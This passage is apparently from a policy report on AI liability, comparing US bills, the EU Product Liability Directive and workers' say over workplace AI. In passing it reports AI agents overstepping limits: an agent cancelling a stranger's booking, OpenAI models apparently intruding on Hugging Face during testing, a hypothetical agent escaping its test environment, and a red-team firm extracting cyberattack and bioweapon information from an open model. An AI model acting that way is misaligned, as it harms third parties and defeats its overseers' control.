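In its summary, the US Senate Judiciary Committee stresses that the bill does not require developers to take particular steps and relies on the threat of damages to make them careful. The law firm Leake & Andersson, in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, said it was unclear whether the administration would support the bill or see it as a burden on developers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

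### Two federal proposals on AI agents

Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. According to Stanciuc, the bill would make developers liable for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. This would help people like the gym customer in Australia whose booking someone else's agent allegedly cancelled.

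Employers already have a similar duty. If a delivery driver injures a pedestrian through careless driving on the job, the employer usually has to pay, even if it hired and trained the driver well. But the pedestrian must prove that the driver was careless. Trahan's draft of the CLAIM Act might go further by requiring a claimant to prove only that the AI agent caused the harm, depending on how the final text defines misconduct.

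Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill covers only hacking and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate liability tests for developers and for operators, the people or companies that run an agent. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

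Roll Call had described the plan as making developers liable for "reckless design". Recklessness means ignoring a known danger, which is much harder to prove than failing to notice a danger one should have noticed, so the bill's final wording will matter a great deal. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators had introduced the bill, while Hawley's own release, in Targeted News Service, says only that they announced it.

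In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack, because it was testing them for that ability. A case under the senators' bill would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, but under the CLAIM Act, Hugging Face could apparently win even if those safeguards were reasonable.

Paul Ohm's proposal at the September hearing falls between the two bills. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. He would reserve strict liability for cyber incidents that lead to death or serious physical injury.

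### New Jersey and Colorado

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products. Providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots does not injure users, and could be liable even after taking all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots as well as companion apps. It applies to businesses that make chatbots available, not only to developers, so a florist could be liable if a chatbot on its website injured a user.

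The duty protects users, so it may not help people attacked by a user, such as Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. A5607 would also generally bar companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years. This protects privacy, but a family that learns the cause of a death after the logs are deleted may have lost the best evidence.

The bill follows model legislation by EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. A committee approved it 5 to 1, with one abstention, on 19 October, and it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November. A competing New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent certain harmful conduct. Companies that made reasonable efforts would have a defence.

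Colorado's 2026 rule divides fault between developer and deployer. Suppose an employer's software wrongly leads to a worker's dismissal and costs her $100,000. If a court put 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the employer, they would owe $70,000 and $30,000. This is fairer to a careful employer than making it answer for the developer's mistakes. But if each company pays only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the worker loses $70,000. The AI LEAD Act would put that loss on the employer. The Fulcrum points out that a worker in a state with no AI law would have different legal options.

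| Measure | Who pays | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or in some cases deployer | Negligence, a broken promise, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Senate bill, introduced 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Liability despite reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Lack of reasonable safeguards for developers, recklessness for operators | Announced October 2026 |
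| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot provider, including a business that only offers the chatbot | Liability despite reasonable care | In committee, November 2026 |
| Colorado's rule | Developer and deployer | Each party's fault | Adopted 2026 |

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Any state legislature could adopt it. The bill would have courts treat developing frontier models like blasting with explosives. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, and could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously.

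The ARCH Act would define harm as catastrophic if it involved at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the Illinois audit law and the FRONTIER Act, it would add up deaths and injuries from one developer's models over 12 months. A developer would be strictly liable if its chatbot caused 120 suicides in different cities within a year, but if the chatbot caused 99, each family would have to sue under ordinary law.

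If several frontier developers contributed to the same model, victims could collect the full award from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. Deployers, cloud providers, universities and users would be exempt unless they belonged to the same group as the developer. Victims could still sue them under other laws.

In a summary of the ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute (2026) justifies the bill's approach by arguing that frontier AI remains dangerous even when companies are careful, that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the company has access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms. The bill would address the last problem by voiding any contract that made another business cover a frontier developer's liability.

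A companion proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply product liability to AI harms. It would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, and would also allow claims against distributors and deployers.

Strict liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation, which may be harder in the suicide cases. The families in the example of 120 suicides would have to show that the chatbot caused at least 100 of them.

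### What the choice of rule changes

Suppose an accident with a model would cost $10 billion and has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $20 million. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected losses by $30 million a year, which is more than it costs.

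If courts apply negligence correctly, the company spends $20 million on the precaution, because it then owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. If it skipped the precaution, it would be careless and face $50 million a year in expected damages. Under strict liability, the company also takes the precaution, because safety and the remaining expected damages cost $20 million each, for a total of $40 million, which is still less than the $50 million it would expect to pay if it did nothing.

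The two rules make the company equally safe here, but victims bear the remaining $20 million a year under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability.

That difference can affect whether the company releases the model. Suppose the model earns $35 million a year before safety costs and brings no other benefits. After the precaution, the company makes $15 million a year, while the public still faces $20 million in expected harm. The model does more harm than good, but under negligence the company would still profit from releasing it. Under strict liability the company would lose $5 million a year, so it would not release the model.

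### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argued at length for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant failed to take a particular precaution. A victim's lawyers may find a missing filter, but they are less likely to prove that the company should have spent two more years on safety research or not built the model. Under strict liability, the court does not need to identify the missing precaution. The company knows its own systems best and has a financial reason to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

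In the worked example, suppose the $20 million precaution is a new research method that no outsider has heard of. The company could skip it and still persuade a court that it had followed normal industry practice. Under strict liability, it would pay for the accident regardless of industry practice.

Weil also proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Companies would then pay for the risk before such a disaster happened. For example, if an agent escaped its test environment and caused $1 million in damage, and evidence showed that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the court could add $100 million, the expected loss from the disaster, to the $1 million award.

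This idea is clever but hard to put into practice. Judges would have to estimate tiny probabilities, just as verifiers would under the FRONTIER Act. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the actual damages are constitutional, and the award in the example would be 100 times the actual damages.

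In October 2026, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) again urged changes to make companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In November, *The Conversation* published a similar argument for shifting the risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI. Factkeepers republished it as *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026).

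### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has given a qualified defence of negligence. A good argument for negligence is that companies rarely capture all the benefits of what they make. Suppose the model in the example that earns $35 million also gives doctors and patients $30 million a year in benefits that they don't pay for. The total benefit is $65 million, while the precaution and the remaining harm together cost $40 million, so the public is better off with the model. But under strict liability the company would lose $5 million a year and keep the model off the market, whereas under negligence it would release it.

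The argument is weaker when the people at risk are not the people who benefit. A patient might accept a small danger for a better diagnosis, but someone who loses power because an AI agent attacked the grid gets nothing in return. A government could also subsidise useful models directly and still make developers pay for accidents.

Negligence also distinguishes a developer that took sensible steps against criminals from one that took none. This distinction matters because a criminal who misuses a model chooses to cause the harm. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. That supports a stronger duty to guard against misuse, but not necessarily a duty to pay for every crime.

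Negligence works well only if courts can find out enough to judge a company's precautions. A judge can't decide that the $20 million precaution was worth taking if nobody outside the company knows it exists. The audits in earlier proposals could help, because their reports might show courts what careful developers do. Negligence may be good enough for ordinary chatbot harms, where courts can compare competing products. The case for strict liability is strongest for rare disasters involving frontier AI, where there is little normal practice to compare a company with.

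### Companies that cannot pay

Neither rule works if the company has too little money. Suppose the company in the worked example has only $2 billion. It cannot pay more than that for any accident, so its expected loss without the precaution is 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million a year. The precaution costs $20 million and saves the company at most $10 million, so the company skips it under either rule, even though the public would gain from it.

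In the simple model, strict liability performs slightly worse than negligence. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from all liability and saves it $10 million. Under strict liability, the company would still have to pay after an accident, so the precaution saves only 0.3% of $2 billion, or $6 million. A company would need to have about $6.7 billion to lose before strict liability made the precaution worthwhile, compared with $4 billion under negligence. This comparison holds only if courts can reliably identify negligence, but it means that a strict liability law should also ensure that companies can pay. The ARCH Act does not require them to have insurance.

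Compulsory insurance could restore the company's incentive to take the precaution. If the law required $10 billion in cover, an insurer would charge at least $50 million a year without the precaution and at least $20 million with it. The company would spend $20 million on safety to save $30 million in premiums. Victims could also collect from the insurer.

This works only if the required cover is large enough and the insurer checks how careful the company is. If the requirement were $1 billion, the discount for taking the precaution would be about $3 million, far too little to persuade the company to take it. An insurer that could not tell careful companies from careless ones would charge both the same. The company would then have even less reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for its accidents.

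### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer. In the 19th century, steam-boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect boilers and refused to cover dangerous ones. But insurers can also simply collect premiums and pay claims, or loosen their safety requirements to win customers from competitors.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines when insurance succeeds or fails as a form of regulation. Insurers have the most room to reduce harm where companies would otherwise take too little care, for example because they could not pay for an accident, face intense competition or underestimate rare dangers. How far insurers succeed depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. The paper finds considerable potential in frontier AI but argues that the market is unlikely to realise it without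 government help.

The paper suggests making insurance compulsory for catastrophic risks but not for routine claims, and encouraging the creation of a specialist insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If the leading developers shared a mutual, each would pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to demand good safety practices. Under the proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would still bear all the risk. However, the few members of a mutual might agree to be lenient with one another.

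Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance, and after a large accident they all contribute to a shared fund. In return, the law caps their total liability. A cap makes insurance easier to buy, but it leaves companies with no financial reason to prevent losses above it.

### How insurers treat AI now

Insurers were moving to limit their cover for AI when the latest bills appeared. Since January 2026, American insurers that use standard policy wording from the data company Verisk have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at that time to exclude them.

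Insurers can cope with one company's large loss, but a fault in a popular model could harm the customers of thousands of deployers on the same day. Insurers also have few past accidents on which to base premiums.

Some specialists do sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering cover for losses from faulty chatbots through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies suit a business like Air Canada better than a developer facing a $10 billion claim. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Cover of $300 million would meet 3% of the loss in the worked example.

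If a law required $10 billion in insurance now, developers might be unable to buy it. Legislators could start with a lower amount and raise it as the insurance market grew, or let developers meet part of the requirement by setting money aside. A low starting amount would compensate some victims but do little at first to change how companies behave.

### Small businesses and open models

Small deployers would fare best under the ARCH Act, which exempts them, and worst under New Jersey's A5607, which could make a florist liable without fault. A florist cannot test or repair the underlying model, and it is unlikely to win a dispute with OpenAI. This weakens the usual argument for suing deployers, which is that the victim knows who the deployer is and the deployer can recover the money from its supplier. New Jersey could keep strict liability for developers and large providers and make small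 businesses liable only for their own negligence.

Open models are a harder case because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model and its derivatives. A small company that removed the safeguards would not face strict liability, since only frontier developers are liable under the Act.

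Under the AI LEAD Act, the original developer of an open model might remain liable for harm caused after someone else strips out its safeguards. The bill excludes harm that results solely from a substantial modification, but a change does not count as substantial if the developer could reasonably have anticipated it. Developers of open models know that people will try to remove the safeguards.

Such rules could persuade American developers to stop releasing powerful models openly. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. But the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. American victims might struggle to collect damages from a Chinese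 developer, in which case the AI LEAD Act would make an American clinic that used the model liable instead. The clinic might choose a more expensive closed model to avoid that risk, even if the open one was just as good for its patients.

### Do new laws duplicate old ones?

Ohm is confident in existing state law because the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, is flexible. If Ohm is right, new statutes might mainly add confusion. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, by contrast raises the concern that state legislators and judges lack the tools to produce consistent and fair rules without Congress.

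The bills mostly add to existing claims rather than replace them. The ARCH Act expressly preserves negligence and product liability claims, and the AI LEAD Act lets states protect people more strongly than federal law does. A victim could therefore bring several claims over the same accident, although courts would normally not let her collect twice for the same loss. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause does not cover damages, so it would probably not override a state's ARCH Act.

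The bills overlap most with existing law on chatbot injuries, where the Garcia ruling has already allowed negligence and product liability claims to continue. They overlap least when an AI agent causes harm even though its developer took reasonable care. Existing law may give victims nothing in that case, so the CLAIM Act would change more for victims of AI agents than a bill that only restates the duty to be careful.

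## European liability law for AI

American courts are still arguing over whether an AI system is a product, but the European Union has settled the question. Its new directive on defective products makes software companies strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in their software, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 together with the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue for negligence and covered more kinds of harm. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

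### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made claims under national negligence law easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals, without creating a new right to compensation. When an AI system is involved, it can be very hard to prove that a company's breach of duty caused the harm. For example, if a developer used poor training data, the victim would need to show that the data led to the model's answer in her case.

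The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes hiring software and many medical devices. A victim could have asked for an order even before suing, if her claim was plausible and the company had refused a direct request. Courts would have protected trade secrets and limited each order to what was necessary. If a company she was suing disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached the duty in question.

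The directive would also have let courts presume part of the causal link. Suppose a company's delivery robot is designed only for warehouses, but the company sends it into the street, where it turns into a cyclist. The cyclist would have had to meet three conditions:

- The company breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of harm. Ignoring a rule that keeps the robot off the road would count. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not.
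- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did. This is plausible here because nobody designed the robot for traffic.
- The AI system's output caused the harm. The cyclist would have to prove that the robot's turn knocked him over.

The court would then have presumed that the company's breach led to the robot's turn. The company could have rebutted this, for example by showing that the robot would have made the same turn in a warehouse.

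Further conditions depended on the system and on whom the victim was suing.

| Type of claim | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Against the provider of a high-risk system | The provider broke one of the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of faults |
| Against the user of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions or feeding the system irrelevant data would count as a breach |
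| Any claim over a high-risk system | No presumption if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
| Any claim over another AI system | The court had to find it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link |
| Against someone using AI privately | That person had interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set conditions they were required and able to set |

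Under the directive, victims would still have had to prove a breach unless the company defied a disclosure order, which courts could have issued only for high-risk systems. A family suing over a general-purpose chatbot would probably have had to rely on national rules to get the company's records. The directive also would not have applied when a person caused the harm after considering an AI system's advice.

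### Why the Commission withdrew it

In the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate, though easier rules of proof had more support, particularly among smaller firms. The Commission proposed only the easier rules of proof and planned to reconsider strict liability and insurance five years after the deadline for national laws.

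By February 2025 the Commission was planning to withdraw even this compromise. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting a parliamentary committee's opinion on the directive, welcomed the plan, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* (Werner, 2025) reports that his draft called the directive premature, unsupported by evidence and a possible threat to innovation.

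Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the directive, defended it as a way to harmonise 27 national liability laws. He did not expect it to create an administrative problem for companies, but he was willing to drop it if it brought no benefit (Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed national governments, telling the Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but that governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Some members of the Parliament wanted to challenge the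 withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee rejected the idea in December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

### Software as a product

The surviving measure, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), is usually called the Product Liability Directive and replaces a 1985 law. It counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and it treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

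A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every possible danger in a warning. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The directive does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. A company might therefore argue that dangerous advice from its chatbot is only information. The victim could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. European courts may then have to separate design from content, which proved difficult in Megan Garcia's case.

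If a German company sells a health app that runs on an American developer's model, and a defect in the model injures a user, the user can claim full compensation from either company. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's official representative in the EU are liable too. A distributor can also be liable if the victim cannot identify any responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Companies that substantially modify a product or sell it under their own brand count as manufacturers, but businesses that only use the software do not.

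Only individuals can claim for their losses, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

Compensation covers losses caused by the harm, such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether victims also receive money for pain and suffering. Contracts cannot limit what a company owes a victim, and national laws cannot cap it.

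### Evidence and presumptions

Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If a victim sues and shows that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and the court can order it to present technical material in an understandable form. This disclosure duty is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European courts have traditionally given claimants little access to a company's files.

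Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, courts must also presume that the defect caused the harm.

A broader presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the case. The victim then only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The directive mentions machine learning as one possible source of complexity, and victims do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that they face these difficulties. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

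A manufacturer can also use the development risk defence, which protects it from liability if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This could matter a great deal for AI models, whose behaviour sometimes surprises their developers. But that knowledge includes what experts learn while the manufacturer can still update the product, so a developer that keeps control of a model for years would find it harder to use this defence.

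### National laws are running late

The EU's Product Liability Directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write its own version. In August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Reed Smith also notes that the directive was corrected to cover products marketed after 8 December rather than after 9 December.

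Some delays in putting the directive into national law will affect victims. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has done this, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. In a country without a new law, a company could argue that the old rules do not cover software.

The national versions also differ. Finland's draft omits the development risk defence, while Germany's keeps it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Denmark would let courts order companies to compile new documents from existing information, but Finland would not. Finland would also rule out fines for companies that refuse to disclose evidence. Its courts would still have to presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, which may put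 enough pressure on the company to disclose it.

### A patient and a job applicant

Suppose a hospital buys new diagnostic software in 2027, and the software marks a patient's scan as clear although the scan shows a tumour. Doctors find the tumour eight months later. The patient needs more surgery than she would have needed earlier and loses €30,000 in wages.

One missed tumour does not prove a defect, because no diagnostic test is perfect. But another doctor's opinion that the tumour was clearly visible could make the patient's claim plausible, and the manufacturer would then have to disclose its test results. If the results showed that the software often missed such tumours, she could use them to prove a defect. If they were too complex to settle the matter, she might only have to show that a defect was likely. Delayed treatment is a typical result of a missed tumour, so the court could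 presume that the defect caused her harm. The manufacturer might answer that she would have needed the same surgery anyway.

If the hospital's doctor had also overlooked the tumour, the manufacturer would still owe the patient full compensation. She could sue the hospital separately under national medical negligence law. The withdrawn directive might not have helped her with that claim if the doctor had used the software's result only as advice.

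Suppose an employer's software rejects a woman for a job because it gives lower scores to applicants who have taken maternity leave. The Product Liability Directive does not help her, because discrimination alone does not count as damage, and lost pay counts only if it results from an injury, damaged property or lost data.

The rejected applicant would have to rely mainly on national laws against discrimination, which implement EU equality rules. Under those rules, once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find because she sees only her own rejection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, can help by entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. It also entitles them to compensation if a breach harms them.

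The AI Liability Directive would have given a job applicant rejected by hiring software another way to get evidence. The AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, so a court could have ordered the provider to disclose records of its training data. If the data broke the Act's quality rules, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced her rejection. National law would still have determined whether she could get compensation. If a recruiter had read the software's score and then rejected her, the employer could have argued that the software only gave advice. Employers in New York can avoid bias audits with much the same argument.

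People who lose only money face a similar gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money. It reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its agent. Such a customer would have to claim under contract, consumer or negligence law, and some countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

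### Should Europe pass another law?

A July 2025 study for the European Parliament concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI. It called for a separate strict liability law for these systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. The study's author, Andrea Bertolini, considered existing rules inadequate for AI systems that are complex, opaque and autonomous (CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*). Reviving the 2022 proposal would not satisfy this criticism, because victims would still have to prove fault.

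According to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*, an earlier study by the Parliament's research service recommended a regulation on liability for all software. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so victims would not have to wait for 27 national laws.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, argues in an article for the think tank CEPA that large AI developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller European firms. He also says that discrimination claims are often worth too little to justify the cost of proving them. For example, if the rejected woman had been one of ten equally strong candidates, a court that compensated her only for the lost chance might award a tenth of a year's pay, or €4,000. Lawyers and technical experts could easily cost more than that.

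Opponents say Europe already has enough rules. In the October 2026 debate, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, pointed to the AI Act and warned that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said the Act deals adequately with the risks of autonomous agents. But Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of the Act's lead negotiators, has pointed out that fines under the Act do not compensate victims.

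No court has yet applied the new Product Liability Directive, so it would be reasonable to wait for evidence on injury claims. Waiting will do little for the job applicant, because the directive excludes her loss however courts interpret the rest of it.

Strict liability for high-risk AI might not cover a general-purpose model that attacks another company during a test, because the AI Act's high-risk category depends largely on what a system is for. Hugging Face could not claim for the intrusion under the Product Liability Directive either, because only individuals can claim for their losses under it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. National governments would have to agree to it, and Síkela says they were unwilling to accept even the milder 2022 proposal.

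## Workers' say over AI at work

Employees can sometimes change an AI system before their employer starts using it, whereas liability law compensates people after a system has harmed them. Works councils give employees this opportunity in Germany, and Hollywood's writers have negotiated limits on AI through their union. California instead gives employees individual rights through legislation.

### A German employer buys monitoring software

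Suppose a German mail-order company with 600 employees wants two AI tools. One measures how fast warehouse staff pack parcels and flags the slowest. The other ranks job applicants. The staff have elected a works council, so the company must follow the *Works Constitution Act* (2001).

The company must tell the works council about both tools early enough for the council's suggestions and concerns to influence the plans. The council may not understand how the software calculates a score, so it can call in an outside expert at the company's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but the law has presumed this need since 2021 when a council has to assess AI. The council and the company must still agree on the expert and the fee.

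The company also needs the council's consent for the packing tool. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act requires consent for technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that equipment only has to be suitable for monitoring, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021). Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, estimates that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. In 2018 the court even applied the rule to an Excel spreadsheet of attendance records.

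The applicant-ranking tool comes under a different rule. Guidelines for selecting staff need the works council's approval, even if an AI system draws them up. If the tool's criteria amount to such guidelines, the council can object to them. The applicants have no vote because they don't yet work for the company.

The council might accept the packing tool if managers see only team averages and the company deletes individual records after 30 days. The two sides would put these conditions in a works agreement, which binds the company.

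If the company and the council cannot agree on the packing tool, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or ask the labour court to appoint one. The chair stays out of the first vote and breaks a tie in the second. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, so the council can't block the tool forever. But the company may not use the tool until then, and the council can ask a court to enforce this. That gives a company in a hurry a good reason to compromise.

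### ChatGPT through a private account

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court limited these rights in a case about a medical technology manufacturer. The company had published guidelines on its intranet that allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. According to the law firm Littler, which obtained the ruling, employees had to open and pay for private accounts to use them. The works council asked for a temporary injunction to ban the tools and take the guidelines off the intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

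The court refused, finding no right of co-determination under the rules on workplace conduct, monitoring or health protection, according to Employment Law Worldview. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but their employer could not open their accounts.

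The decision is narrow. The monitoring rule would probably have applied if the company had bought its own ChatGPT accounts and managers could read the logs. A higher court could also disagree. But the ruling gives employers an odd incentive to let staff buy their own AI tools, since a company licence would involve the works council. Employees may also feel pressure to use ChatGPT, even when it is voluntary, if colleagues who use it finish their reports twice as fast.

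Another court has suggested a narrower test for staff councils, the public-sector equivalent of works councils. Equipment would need their consent only if it creates actual "monitoring pressure", according to the law firm GÖRG (2024). If the Federal Labour Court adopted this test for companies, an attendance spreadsheet might no longer need consent, but software that flags slow packers surely still would.

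### What Hollywood's writers negotiated

The United States has no works councils, so American employees mostly influence technology through union contracts. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The studios wanted to put off discussing AI until the next negotiations in 2026, according to Fortune (2023). Writers worried that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire them only to revise the results. Revisions pay much less than original scripts, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) points out.

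The strike lasted almost five months. The Guild's guide, *Artificial Intelligence* (WGA, 2026), lists the terms it won:

- AI is not a writer, and text that it produces does not count as literary material.
- If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay to revise, it must treat the writer as the screenplay's first writer when it calculates pay and credit.
- A writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require it.
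- The studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over contains AI-generated text.
- The Guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

The term on AI-generated screenplays protects writers' income most directly. A studio can still generate a draft, but it can no longer save money by paying a writer the lower fee for rewriting it.

The biggest gap in the 2023 contract was AI training. Fortune noted that nothing in it stopped studios from training AI on scripts they owned. The 2026 contract keeps the earlier terms and requires studios to notify the Guild when they license writers' work for AI training. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

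Under the contract (WGA, 2026), this duty applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public. A studio that trained its own in-house model would not have to notify the Guild. Even when the duty applies, the Guild cannot veto the licence or insist that writers get a share. The A.V. Club wrote that the change makes such licences "slightly more onerous" for studios (*Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*).

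If the Guild asks, the studios must also meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it. These meetings matter more now because the contract runs for four years instead of three, until May 2030 (WGA, 2026), and AI could change screenwriting a great deal before the writers can bargain over a new one.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

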